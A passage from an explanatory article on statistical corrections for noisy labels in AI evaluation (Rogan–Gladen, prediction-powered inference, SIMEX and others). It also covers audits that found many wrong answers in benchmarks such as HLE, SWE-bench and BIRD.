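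Alisamir, Ringeval and Portet (2022), in *Dynamic Time-Alignment of Dimensional Annotations of Emotion using Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how hard it can be to interpret a score after a learned correction. They trained one network to adjust emotion ratings and another to predict the adjusted ratings from audio. The training rewarded adjustments that kept the general shape of the ratings and made them easier to predict. For arousal in a set of French conversations, agreement between predictions and ratings rose from 0.53 with the original ratings to 0.72 with the adjusted ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

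Some of the gain may come from removing real delays. But the adjustment would also raise the score by removing from the ratings emotion that people saw in a speaker's face and that the audio didn't reveal. Agreement among the raters rose slightly after the adjustment, from 0.48 to 0.53. This is weak evidence that the adjustment removed real delays, because the network had fitted all their ratings to the same audio. Agreement fell for the Hungarian recordings, where it had been lowest before the adjustment.

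Smoother labels can also raise scores simply because they are easier to predict. *A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress* (Baird, Schumann and colleagues, 2021) combined arousal ratings with measurements such as heart rate and skin conductance. Average agreement between the models and the labels was 0.38 with ratings alone, 0.45 with ratings from two people and three bodily signals, and 0.53 with the bodily signals alone. In an example from one speaker, the labels varied less at each of these steps. Baird and colleagues suspect that this smoothing explains part of the improvement, although their single best result came from a mixture of ratings and bodily signals.

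Evaluators can guard against these problems by choosing the correction before they see any system's output and using the same one for every system. They can estimate α from sale prices or separate data, and a rating delay from measured reaction times. Mariooryad and Busso estimated a common delay from the training recordings alone, then applied it to the test recordings. They also estimated delays from facial movements and found that correcting for them improved classifiers that used only speech. This is better evidence of a real delay than an improvement on the facial data would be.

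The most direct way to check a correction is to have people rate something whose true value is already known. *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations* does this with a simple but demanding perception task. People also compare parts of the recording with each other, and their answers are used to adjust the ratings, which brought them closer to the known values. The same correction may not work for emotions, where nobody knows the true values.

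## How can a score be corrected for errors in the labels?

An evaluator can correct a score without correcting individual labels by estimating how large the label errors are and calculating their effect on the score. The formula depends on the type of error, and using the wrong one can make the score less accurate.

### Correlations with noisy ratings

Evaluators often score systems that output numbers, such as essay marks, by the correlation between the output and human ratings. Random errors in the ratings lower this correlation, which statisticians call attenuation. If the errors are independent of both the true value and the system's output, then:

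correlation with label = correlation with true value × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in the labels that comes from the true values. Suppose the true values have a variance of 64 and the label errors add 36. The reliability is 0.64, so even a perfect system has a correlation of only 0.8 with the labels. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction divides the observed correlation by this maximum, so 0.6 becomes 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

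To estimate reliability, the evaluator can have two people rate the same items independently. The correlation between their ratings, r, estimates the reliability of a single rating. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.64, the average of four has 0.88, and the ceiling rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

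Errors in the labels can put a very low ceiling on a judge's correlation with them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 configurations of AI judges with 4,501 human ratings of AI responses to job tasks, given on a nine-point scale by people who had worked in the relevant occupations. Lyu and Thompson estimated the reliability of the occupations' average ratings by repeatedly splitting each occupation's raters into two halves. The averages of the two halves had a typical correlation of only 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full average. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, so even a judge that predicted every occupation's true average would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.30 with the measured averages.

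One of the judges had a correlation of 0.254 with the workers' occupation averages. Dividing by the estimated ceiling of √0.093, or about 0.30, gives 0.83, but this figure is very uncertain. The interval for the correlation between halves runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40 and the corrected correlation between 0.63 and 1.8, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The ceiling also may not apply, because the judge and the workers rated the same responses. If an occupation's sample happened to contain weak responses, both averages would fall. The reliability estimate counts this sampling variation as error, even though it affects the judge's averages too. Lyu and Thompson warn against treating 0.30 as a universal limit.

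Random errors cancel out in an average, so they don't change the expected difference between two average ratings. Noise in the workers' ratings therefore can't explain why Claude Opus 4.7's ratings were 3.23 points lower than theirs on average.

### When a correction should go up instead of down

Suppose a system's root-mean-square error against the labels is 10, and the labels' own root-mean-square error is 6. The system's true error could be above or below 10, depending on how the label errors arose.

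With classical error, each label is the true value plus an independent mistake. *Generalized measurement error* traces this assumption to Spearman and Karl Pearson, and gives the example of an astronomer recording a position through a telescope. If the mistakes are also independent of the system's errors, they inflate the measured error, and the evaluator should subtract them:

true error = √(10² − 6²) = 8

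With Berkson error, the true value is the label plus an independent remainder. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* describes how this arises in research on workers' health. Researchers assign the same estimated exposure to everyone in a group, and each worker's true exposure varies around that figure. The true values therefore vary more than the labels. A system that knows nothing beyond the label can't predict the remainder, so the evaluator should add it:

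true error = √(10² + 6²) = 11.7

A system's output may capture some of what the label leaves out. The system's true error is 10 if its output captures half of what is left out on average, and 8 if it captures all of it. Without any assumption about what the output captures, the true error could be anywhere between 4 and 16.

Correlations behave in the same way. Suppose the labels have a correlation of 0.8 with the true values, and a system's outputs have a correlation of 0.6 with the labels. Under classical error, the system's corrected correlation with the true values is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Under Berkson error, it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if the outputs contain no information about the true values beyond what the labels contain.

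Smoothed labels are closer to the Berkson case because they vary less than the true values. A panel's best estimate from limited evidence leaves out whatever the evidence didn't show, just as a well-calibrated forecast of 70% leaves out whether the event will happen. Repeating the ratings does not reveal this error, since another panel with the same evidence would leave out the same things. An evaluator who estimated label error from disagreement between panels and subtracted it from the system's measured error would make the system look better than it is.

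Many smoothed labels do not fit the Berkson case exactly either. An average forecast that is too close to the base rate, or an appraisal that trails a rising market, is wrong in a predictable direction. If some true values eventually become known, the evaluator can check for this by fitting a line that predicts them from the labels. For example, the evaluator could estimate how much more a building sells for when its appraisal is $100 higher. A difference of $100 is consistent with Berkson error, a smaller one suggests classical error, and a larger one suggests that the appraisals are compressed. Compressed or lagging labels need desmoothing or sharpening before the evaluator adds any correction for the remaining error.

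### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

For right-or-wrong labels, the correction inverts the formula for measured accuracy. Let a be the share of a system's answers that are truly correct. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, accepts correct answers with probability s (its sensitivity) and rejects wrong ones with probability t (its specificity). The share of answers the judge accepts is:

measured accuracy = sa + (1 − t)(1 − a) = (s + t − 1)a + (1 − t)

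Solving for a gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, a measured accuracy of 86% is corrected to (0.86 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 95%. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

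The error rates must be the judge's rates on the answers of the particular system being scored. The earlier system that repeated 6 of the 10 wrong labels among 100 items had a true accuracy of 92% but scored 94%. Under those labels, 88 of its 92 correct answers count as correct and only 2 of its 8 wrong answers count as wrong, so s is 0.957, t is 0.25, and the formula returns 92%. If an evaluator instead assumed that s and t were both 0.9 because 90% of the labels are right, the formula would give 105%.

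Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. Their example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It overstates accuracy for systems that are right less than 75% of the time and understates it for better ones. A system with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with 90% scores 84%, so a 40-point gap shrinks to 24 points.

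To estimate s and t, people label a calibration set that the judge also grades. The corrected score is then uncertain for two reasons, because both the test set and the calibration set are limited. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that includes both:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²t(1 − t)/m₀ + a²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. Grading more test answers shrinks only the first term. To reduce the other two, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide how many correct and wrong answers to add.

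### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating s and t. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average from the human average on a labelled sample and adds the difference to the judge's overall score. Suppose a judge accepts 86% of 10,000 answers. On a random 200 of them, the judge accepts 85% and people accept 94%. The corrected score is 86% + (94% − 85%) = 95%.

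A version called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

In the example, setting λ to 1 gives 95%, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge and gives the human average of 94%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The evaluator can therefore choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

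The method suits any evaluation that has a small sample with both predictions and gold-standard outcomes, plus a much larger sample with only predictions (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). Standard versions require the evaluator to choose the labelled items without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement for rankings, so the evaluator can use past votes to choose which pair of models people should compare next.

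### What happens as the judge nears chance

Both corrections depend on the judge being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by J, so its variance grows with 1/J². The table shows approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for a system with a true accuracy of 80%. It assumes that people label 200 random answers and that the judge grades an unlimited number.

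| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | J | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Prediction-powered, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 17.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

The 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.8 points. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore much less precise than one that ignores the judge, because it uses the human labels only to learn about the judge, although they also show directly how often the system is right. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples of this kind. With the best λ, it gives little weight to a weak judge.

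Real judges often fall in the unhelpful range. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The Rogan–Gladen method would save human labels, compared with checking random answers directly, for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and system, even if the judge's work were free and unlimited. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, it would save labels for none of the pairs.

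A judge's accuracy can be a misleading guide to how many human labels it saves. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would take about four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right 80.5% of the time. The most useful pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which reduced the number of human labels needed by about 31%.

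Prediction-powered estimates avoid the worst of these losses, but at best they multiply the standard error by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's scores explain. In the study of occupational ratings, R² was at most 0.085, so the largest possible reduction was about 4%. Lyu and Thompson found almost no gain in practice, and fixing λ at 1 made the standard error up to 1.8 times as large for some judges. They also cite a proof that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

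### Sharing one calibration set between systems

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use one calibration set for every system if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, because s and t are then the same for all systems. This could justify its larger variance. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 is calibrated on a system that is right half the time, where it accepts 60% of answers. It then grades a system with a true accuracy of 90% and accepts 84%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 90%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10-point difference between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy in the calibration set, and gives 74%. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

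The assumption is strong, because wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered MMLU-Pro questions, and two larger models judged the answers. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

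| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

With shared calibration, the correction made the mistake larger, and the result still looked certain. When two systems share the same s and t, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. This division can't change which system is ahead, so if the raw ranking is wrong, it only widens the gap. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives −33, almost exactly the published estimate.

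No method was reliable with a judge this poor. With separate calibration, Rogan–Gladen no longer gave falsely confident results, but its intervals were too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the right system first but overstated its lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share calibration, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. In mathematics, where the two models were only 0.3 points apart, the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Shared calibration still gave Qwen 2.5 a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. With PPI++, the estimated gap was less than one point. Checking J for each system also requires human labels for each system, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

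### When the human labels are wrong too

All these corrections treat the human labels in the calibration set as the truth. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a perfect judge gives it 95%, but the people who label the calibration set have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so they accept 86% of the answers. Both Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference would count the difference as judge error and lower the accurate score of 95% to 86%. Choi and colleagues show how to invert the formula for the human labels as well, but this requires the humans' error rates.

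Those error rates can come from an expert who reviews some of the human labels. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) use the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then use the corrected human labels to correct the automated ones. The expert can concentrate on disagreements, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of review. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 answers, and the expert reviews a random 90 of the 900 and finds 3 mistakes. Each reviewed answer represents ten of the 900, so about 30 of the agreed labels are probably wrong.

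In simulations and in tests based on comments from Wikipedia, this method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than that of using the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels carried useful information. It allows the annotators to be biased or share mistakes, but it assumes the expert is right. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the true answer as whatever the review procedure would decide, so the method cannot show whether the procedure is sound.

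### Hui–Walter: two raters and two groups of items

Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs no expert. Two raters judge the same items, which come from two groups with different shares of correct answers. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) points out that estimating a medical test's accuracy without a perfect reference is the same problem as evaluating a classifier on unlabelled data.

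Two groups give six measurements for six unknowns, as in the calibration correction by Hanada and Futami. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) explains that a single group would not be enough because it gives only three measurements for five unknowns.

Suppose two raters judge a system's answers to easy and hard questions:

| Questions | First rater accepts | Second rater accepts | Both accept |
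|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68% | 74% | 58% |
| Hard | 44% | 42% | 30% |

If the raters' decisions on the easy questions were unrelated, both would accept 0.68 × 0.74 = 50% of the answers. They both accept 58% because each responds to whether the answer is correct. This excess in each group and the drop in each rater's acceptance rate from easy to hard questions determine all six unknowns. If both raters are better than chance, the only solution is that the system is right on 80% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, and that the first rater is right 80% of the time and the second 90%.

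The method assumes that the raters err independently given the true answer, and that their error rates are the same in both groups. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI evaluation. Two language models may make the same plausible mistake, and raters probably make more errors on hard questions. If the second rater is a copy of the first, they always agree, so the method estimates that neither makes errors and that the system's accuracy in the two groups is 68% and 44% instead of 80% and 40%. The simple model that Zhang and Martinez fitted underestimated errors for the same reason.

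### A second rater as an instrument

For numerical ratings, a second rater can correct an attenuated slope, which measures how much one quantity changes when another rises by one unit. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how strongly a system responds to the true value. In the example with a true variance of 64 and a label variance of 100, a perfect system's output rises by only 0.64 for each extra point in the label, so the system seems to respond too weakly. The evaluator can replace the label's variance with its covariance with a second, independent label:

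corrected slope = covariance(output, second label) / covariance(first label, second label)

The errors in the two labels are unrelated, so only the true value contributes to their covariance, which is 64. The corrected slope is 64/64 = 1. Economists call the second label an instrument.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies this correction to ratings by language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 job tasks by how much AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 rescored a fifth of them. The correction raised the coefficient on the scores from 0.080 to 0.100 in a regression that used them to help explain wages.

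The independence assumption looks weak here. On 114 tasks that three models scored, the two Claude models' scores had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini's. The extra agreement within a family may come from shared errors, which would inflate the covariance between the labels and make the correction too small. A rater from a different family would therefore be safer, although Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. A second coefficient in the same regression also fell after the correction, from 0.048 to 0.041. The estimate from an instrument unrelated to the ratings was 0.234, so attenuation in the ratings is not the only problem.

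### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, works out the effect of label errors by adding more of them. For the system with a measured error of 10 and labels with a typical error of 6, the evaluator adds random noise with a typical size of 6 to every label and scores the system again, then repeats this with twice the noise variance. The measured error rises to 11.7 and then to 13.1. The squares of the three errors, 100, 136 and 172, lie on a straight line. Extending the line back one step, to labels with no error, gives a square of 64 and therefore an error of 8.

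SIMEX is most useful for complicated statistics that have no simple correction formula. But the points for these statistics usually lie on a curve, and the corrected value depends on which curve the evaluator fits. In the previous example, the slope falls from 0.64 to 0.47 and then to 0.37 as the noise increases. A quadratic curve through these three points, extended to zero noise, gives a slope of 0.88, although the true slope is 1.

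The method needs an estimate of the size of the label errors. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that researchers without validation data can take this estimate from the literature or from experts, and trying a range of plausible values shows how much the result depends on it. SIMEX also assumes classical error. If the labels in the example had Berkson error and the system had no information beyond them, the method would still return 8, although the true value would be 11.7.

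Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, used SIMEX to check a study of 16,940 interview responses. A language model had rated each response for qualities such as clarity and relevance, and they wanted to know which qualities predicted how much a response contributed to the research. Clarity had almost no effect, but noisy ratings could have hidden one. They set the noise level for each quality from the agreement between the model and people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. After the correction, clarity still had no significant effect, and the coefficient for relevance to the research question rose from 0.92 to 1.32. The coefficient for spontaneity, which had looked significant, fell from 0.093 to 0.002.

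The model's agreement with human raters is only a rough substitute for reliability, since they may share errors that alpha doesn't detect. The alphas also came from 100 excerpts selected to include every rating equally often. A sample with more extreme cases than usual tends to raise agreement, so the ratings of ordinary responses may be noisier than the correction allowed for.

### Choosing a correction

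The choice depends mainly on whether the label errors are independent of the system's errors, and on what the evaluator can check against.

| Kind of label | Suitable correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate numerical ratings with random errors | Spearman's correction for correlations, subtraction for squared errors, a second rater for slopes | Independent repeat ratings |
| Noisy ratings used in a complicated statistic | Simulation-extrapolation | A figure for the error variance, and classical error |
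| Averages, appraisals and forecasts | Desmoothing or sharpening first, then adding the remaining error if the system knows nothing beyond the label | Some later outcomes, such as sale prices |
| Right-or-wrong grades, with human labels for a random sample of the same system's answers | Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | Accurate human labels |
| Right-or-wrong grades, with human labels only for other systems | Rogan–Gladen | Error rates that are the same for every system, and a judge well above chance |
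| Human labels that contain errors | Expert review of a random share | A trustworthy expert |
| Right-or-wrong labels with no trustworthy reference | Hui–Walter | Independent raters with the same error rates in both groups |
| Judgments on which people reasonably differ | None, because there is no single true value to recover | Individual votes, for comparison with the system's probabilities |

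## How many benchmark answers are wrong, and what changes when they are fixed?

Researchers who rechecked well-known AI benchmarks have found faults in from about 10% to more than 60% of the items. Fixing the faults raises most systems' scores, by from one point to more than 20, and sometimes changes which system comes first.

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets, including one of ImageNet photographs, and showed that wrong labels can change the ranking of models. Two other teams have had people relabel all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, producing new label sets called ReImageNet and ReaL. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the original labels with both and finds that 11.1% are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two sets agree about the original label's correctness for only 86% of the photographs, so even a complete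 recheck by people leaves the error rate uncertain.

### Exam questions written by experts

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 public questions from over a hundred subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with human experts and its own tools. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that studies of the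 Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The HLE team then ran its own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. The estimate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for flagging questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models tried each question eight times. A second group of experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

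The 73% figure includes questions where only the worked solution was repaired, which doesn't affect scores, so it isn't the share of answers that were wrong. The published scores allow a better estimate, of the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. On the text-only questions, the repairs raised GPT-5.2's score by 9.95 points overall and by 38.04 points on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models.

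In speculative decoding, one language model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. One of the repaired questions was how often drafts are accepted when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because different hardware routines round numbers differently. The corrected answer is 100%, which follows from the algorithm. The rate could still be slightly lower on real hardware, so the answer depends on whether the question is about theory or practice.

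The repairs raised all seven models' scores by 7.8 to 11.5 points and left their ranking unchanged. They also made the models look better calibrated. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36% because the original key had marked some of its confident correct answers wrong. Some of these gains may be overstated, since the experts saw AI models' answers when deciding what to repair.

Errors of this size matter more as models improve. On the changed questions, models earned between a sixth and two-fifths as much credit under the original answer key as they did after the repairs. If a perfect system earned credit on those questions at the same rate, it would score roughly 78% to 84% on the original benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which leaves little room to measure further progress.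 HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. The questions differ, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

Careful vetting does not always prevent errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the several hundred problems in FrontierMath. Its publisher, Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 deletions.

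### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks usually have no reference answer. Instead, the evaluator runs the system's code against tests that people wrote. These tests aren't smoothed, since they are not averages or votes, but their results can still differ from the true value, which is whether the code does what the task asked.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The system reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Project contributors wrote most of these tests for one particular fix, so other correct fixes can fail them. Three engineers reviewed every task before the benchmark's release.

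OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three separate problems, but the description covers only one.

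The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That count is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Few of those probably have tests that reject correct code, since o3 usually passed them, but some could have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. Passing a faulty test can therefore be a sign that a model was trained on the solution.

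OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

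The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these had tests that were too lenient, but that was the engineers' most common complaint for only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or remembering the original fix. Repairing the benchmark could lower some scores as a result.

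### Database queries and logical formulas

Text-to-SQL systems translate a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An evaluator marks a query correct if it returns the same result as the annotator's query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to look for errors in two text-to-SQL benchmarks. SQL experts then checked what the agent flagged and searched for similar cases. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow.

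Most of the faults came from misunderstanding the data. For example, some questions were about the author of a website post, but the annotators looked up the people who had edited it. Other faults came from gaps in background knowledge. For a question about which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, the annotator used a "K-12" enrollment column, which also includes kindergarten.

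Benchmarks for translating English into formal logic have similar errors. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 items from FOLIO and 42 of 100 from MALLS. Some had mistakes such as unbalanced parentheses, so no valid answer could match them. Others were valid but meant something different from the English sentence.

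Correcting FOLIO raised the scores of three language models by 11 to 23 points, and correcting MALLS raised them by 16 to 20. The models also received a corrected list of the terms to use in their formulas, so not all of the gain comes from fairer marking.

Gemma 4 scored 66% on the original MALLS items, but only 58% of the formulas were right, so it probably reproduced some of the wrong ones. The list of terms it received came from those formulas and may have steered it towards them. GPT-4 generated the formulas, so a similar model could also make the same mistakes.

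### Why difficult benchmarks collect errors

HLE tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to expert review. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. Reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so they could also miss wrong keys.

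The effect of a filter follows from a short formula, which Guo uses for images:

error rate after filtering = πc / f

Here π is the share of items with wrong answers before filtering, c is the share of those items that the models fail, and f is the share of all items that they fail.

Suppose a builder starts with 2,000 items, of which 100 (5%) have wrong answers, and keeps only the items that a set of models fail. If the models fail 20% of the 1,900 sound items and 95% of the faulty ones, 380 sound items and 95 faulty ones remain, so the error rate rises from 5% to 20%. If better models fail only 5% of the sound items, 95 of each remain, and half the benchmark's answers are wrong. Items filtered with stronger models therefore need more careful checking afterwards.

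Guo used 66 image classifiers to filter ImageNet for photographs that all of them got wrong, which left 1,892. Of those whose labels could be clearly judged, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The filter kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the photographs it kept were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognized, which is the kind a benchmark builder would want. On CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of all labels are wrong, one of the strictest filters kept 13 images, and 7 of them had wrong labels.

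Human review after filtering can remove many of these label errors. ImageNet-A started with photographs that a classifier got wrong, from which people selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo had an annotator check 200 of the published images without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could judge 140 of them and found wrong labels on 10%, about the same rate as in ImageNet. This evidence is weak because the other 60 images were unclear, so the true rate among the 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

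Filtered images can be hard even when their labels are right. Guo took photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and tested 36 other models on them. The other models' accuracy was 22% overall, and 44% on the 444 photographs where both relabellings confirmed the label and found no other class.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared directly

The published rates differ partly because auditors checked different kinds of items and counted different things as faults.

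| Benchmark | Items the auditors checked | What they counted as a fault | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | All 50,000 photographs | The labelled object is not in the photograph | 11.1% or 15.7% |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | Text-only questions | The answer conflicts with published research | 29% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | The task is impossible or extremely difficult as written | 59.4% |
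| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, flagged by a filter | Tests too strict or too lenient, or a poor description | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 |
| FrontierMath | All problems | An error that needed a correction or deletion | 42% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | All 498 examples | A wrong query, wrong background facts or an ambiguous question | 52.8% |
| FOLIO | 275 validation items | A wrong formula, with ambiguity counted separately | 42.5% |

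Error rates can change considerably depending on whether ambiguous examples count as errors. The BIRD figure includes 78 examples with ambiguous questions. Some of these also have other faults, so the rate would be at least 37% if ambiguity were not counted. Brunello and colleagues count ambiguous sentences separately. Including them would raise the error rate from 42.5% to 47% for FOLIO and from 42% to 74% for MALLS.

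Reported error rates also depend on how thoroughly auditors look. An earlier team had found errors in 32.3% of the same BIRD examples. Jin and Zhu included those errors and added others they found, which raised the figure by about 20 percentage points.

### Finding errors with AI

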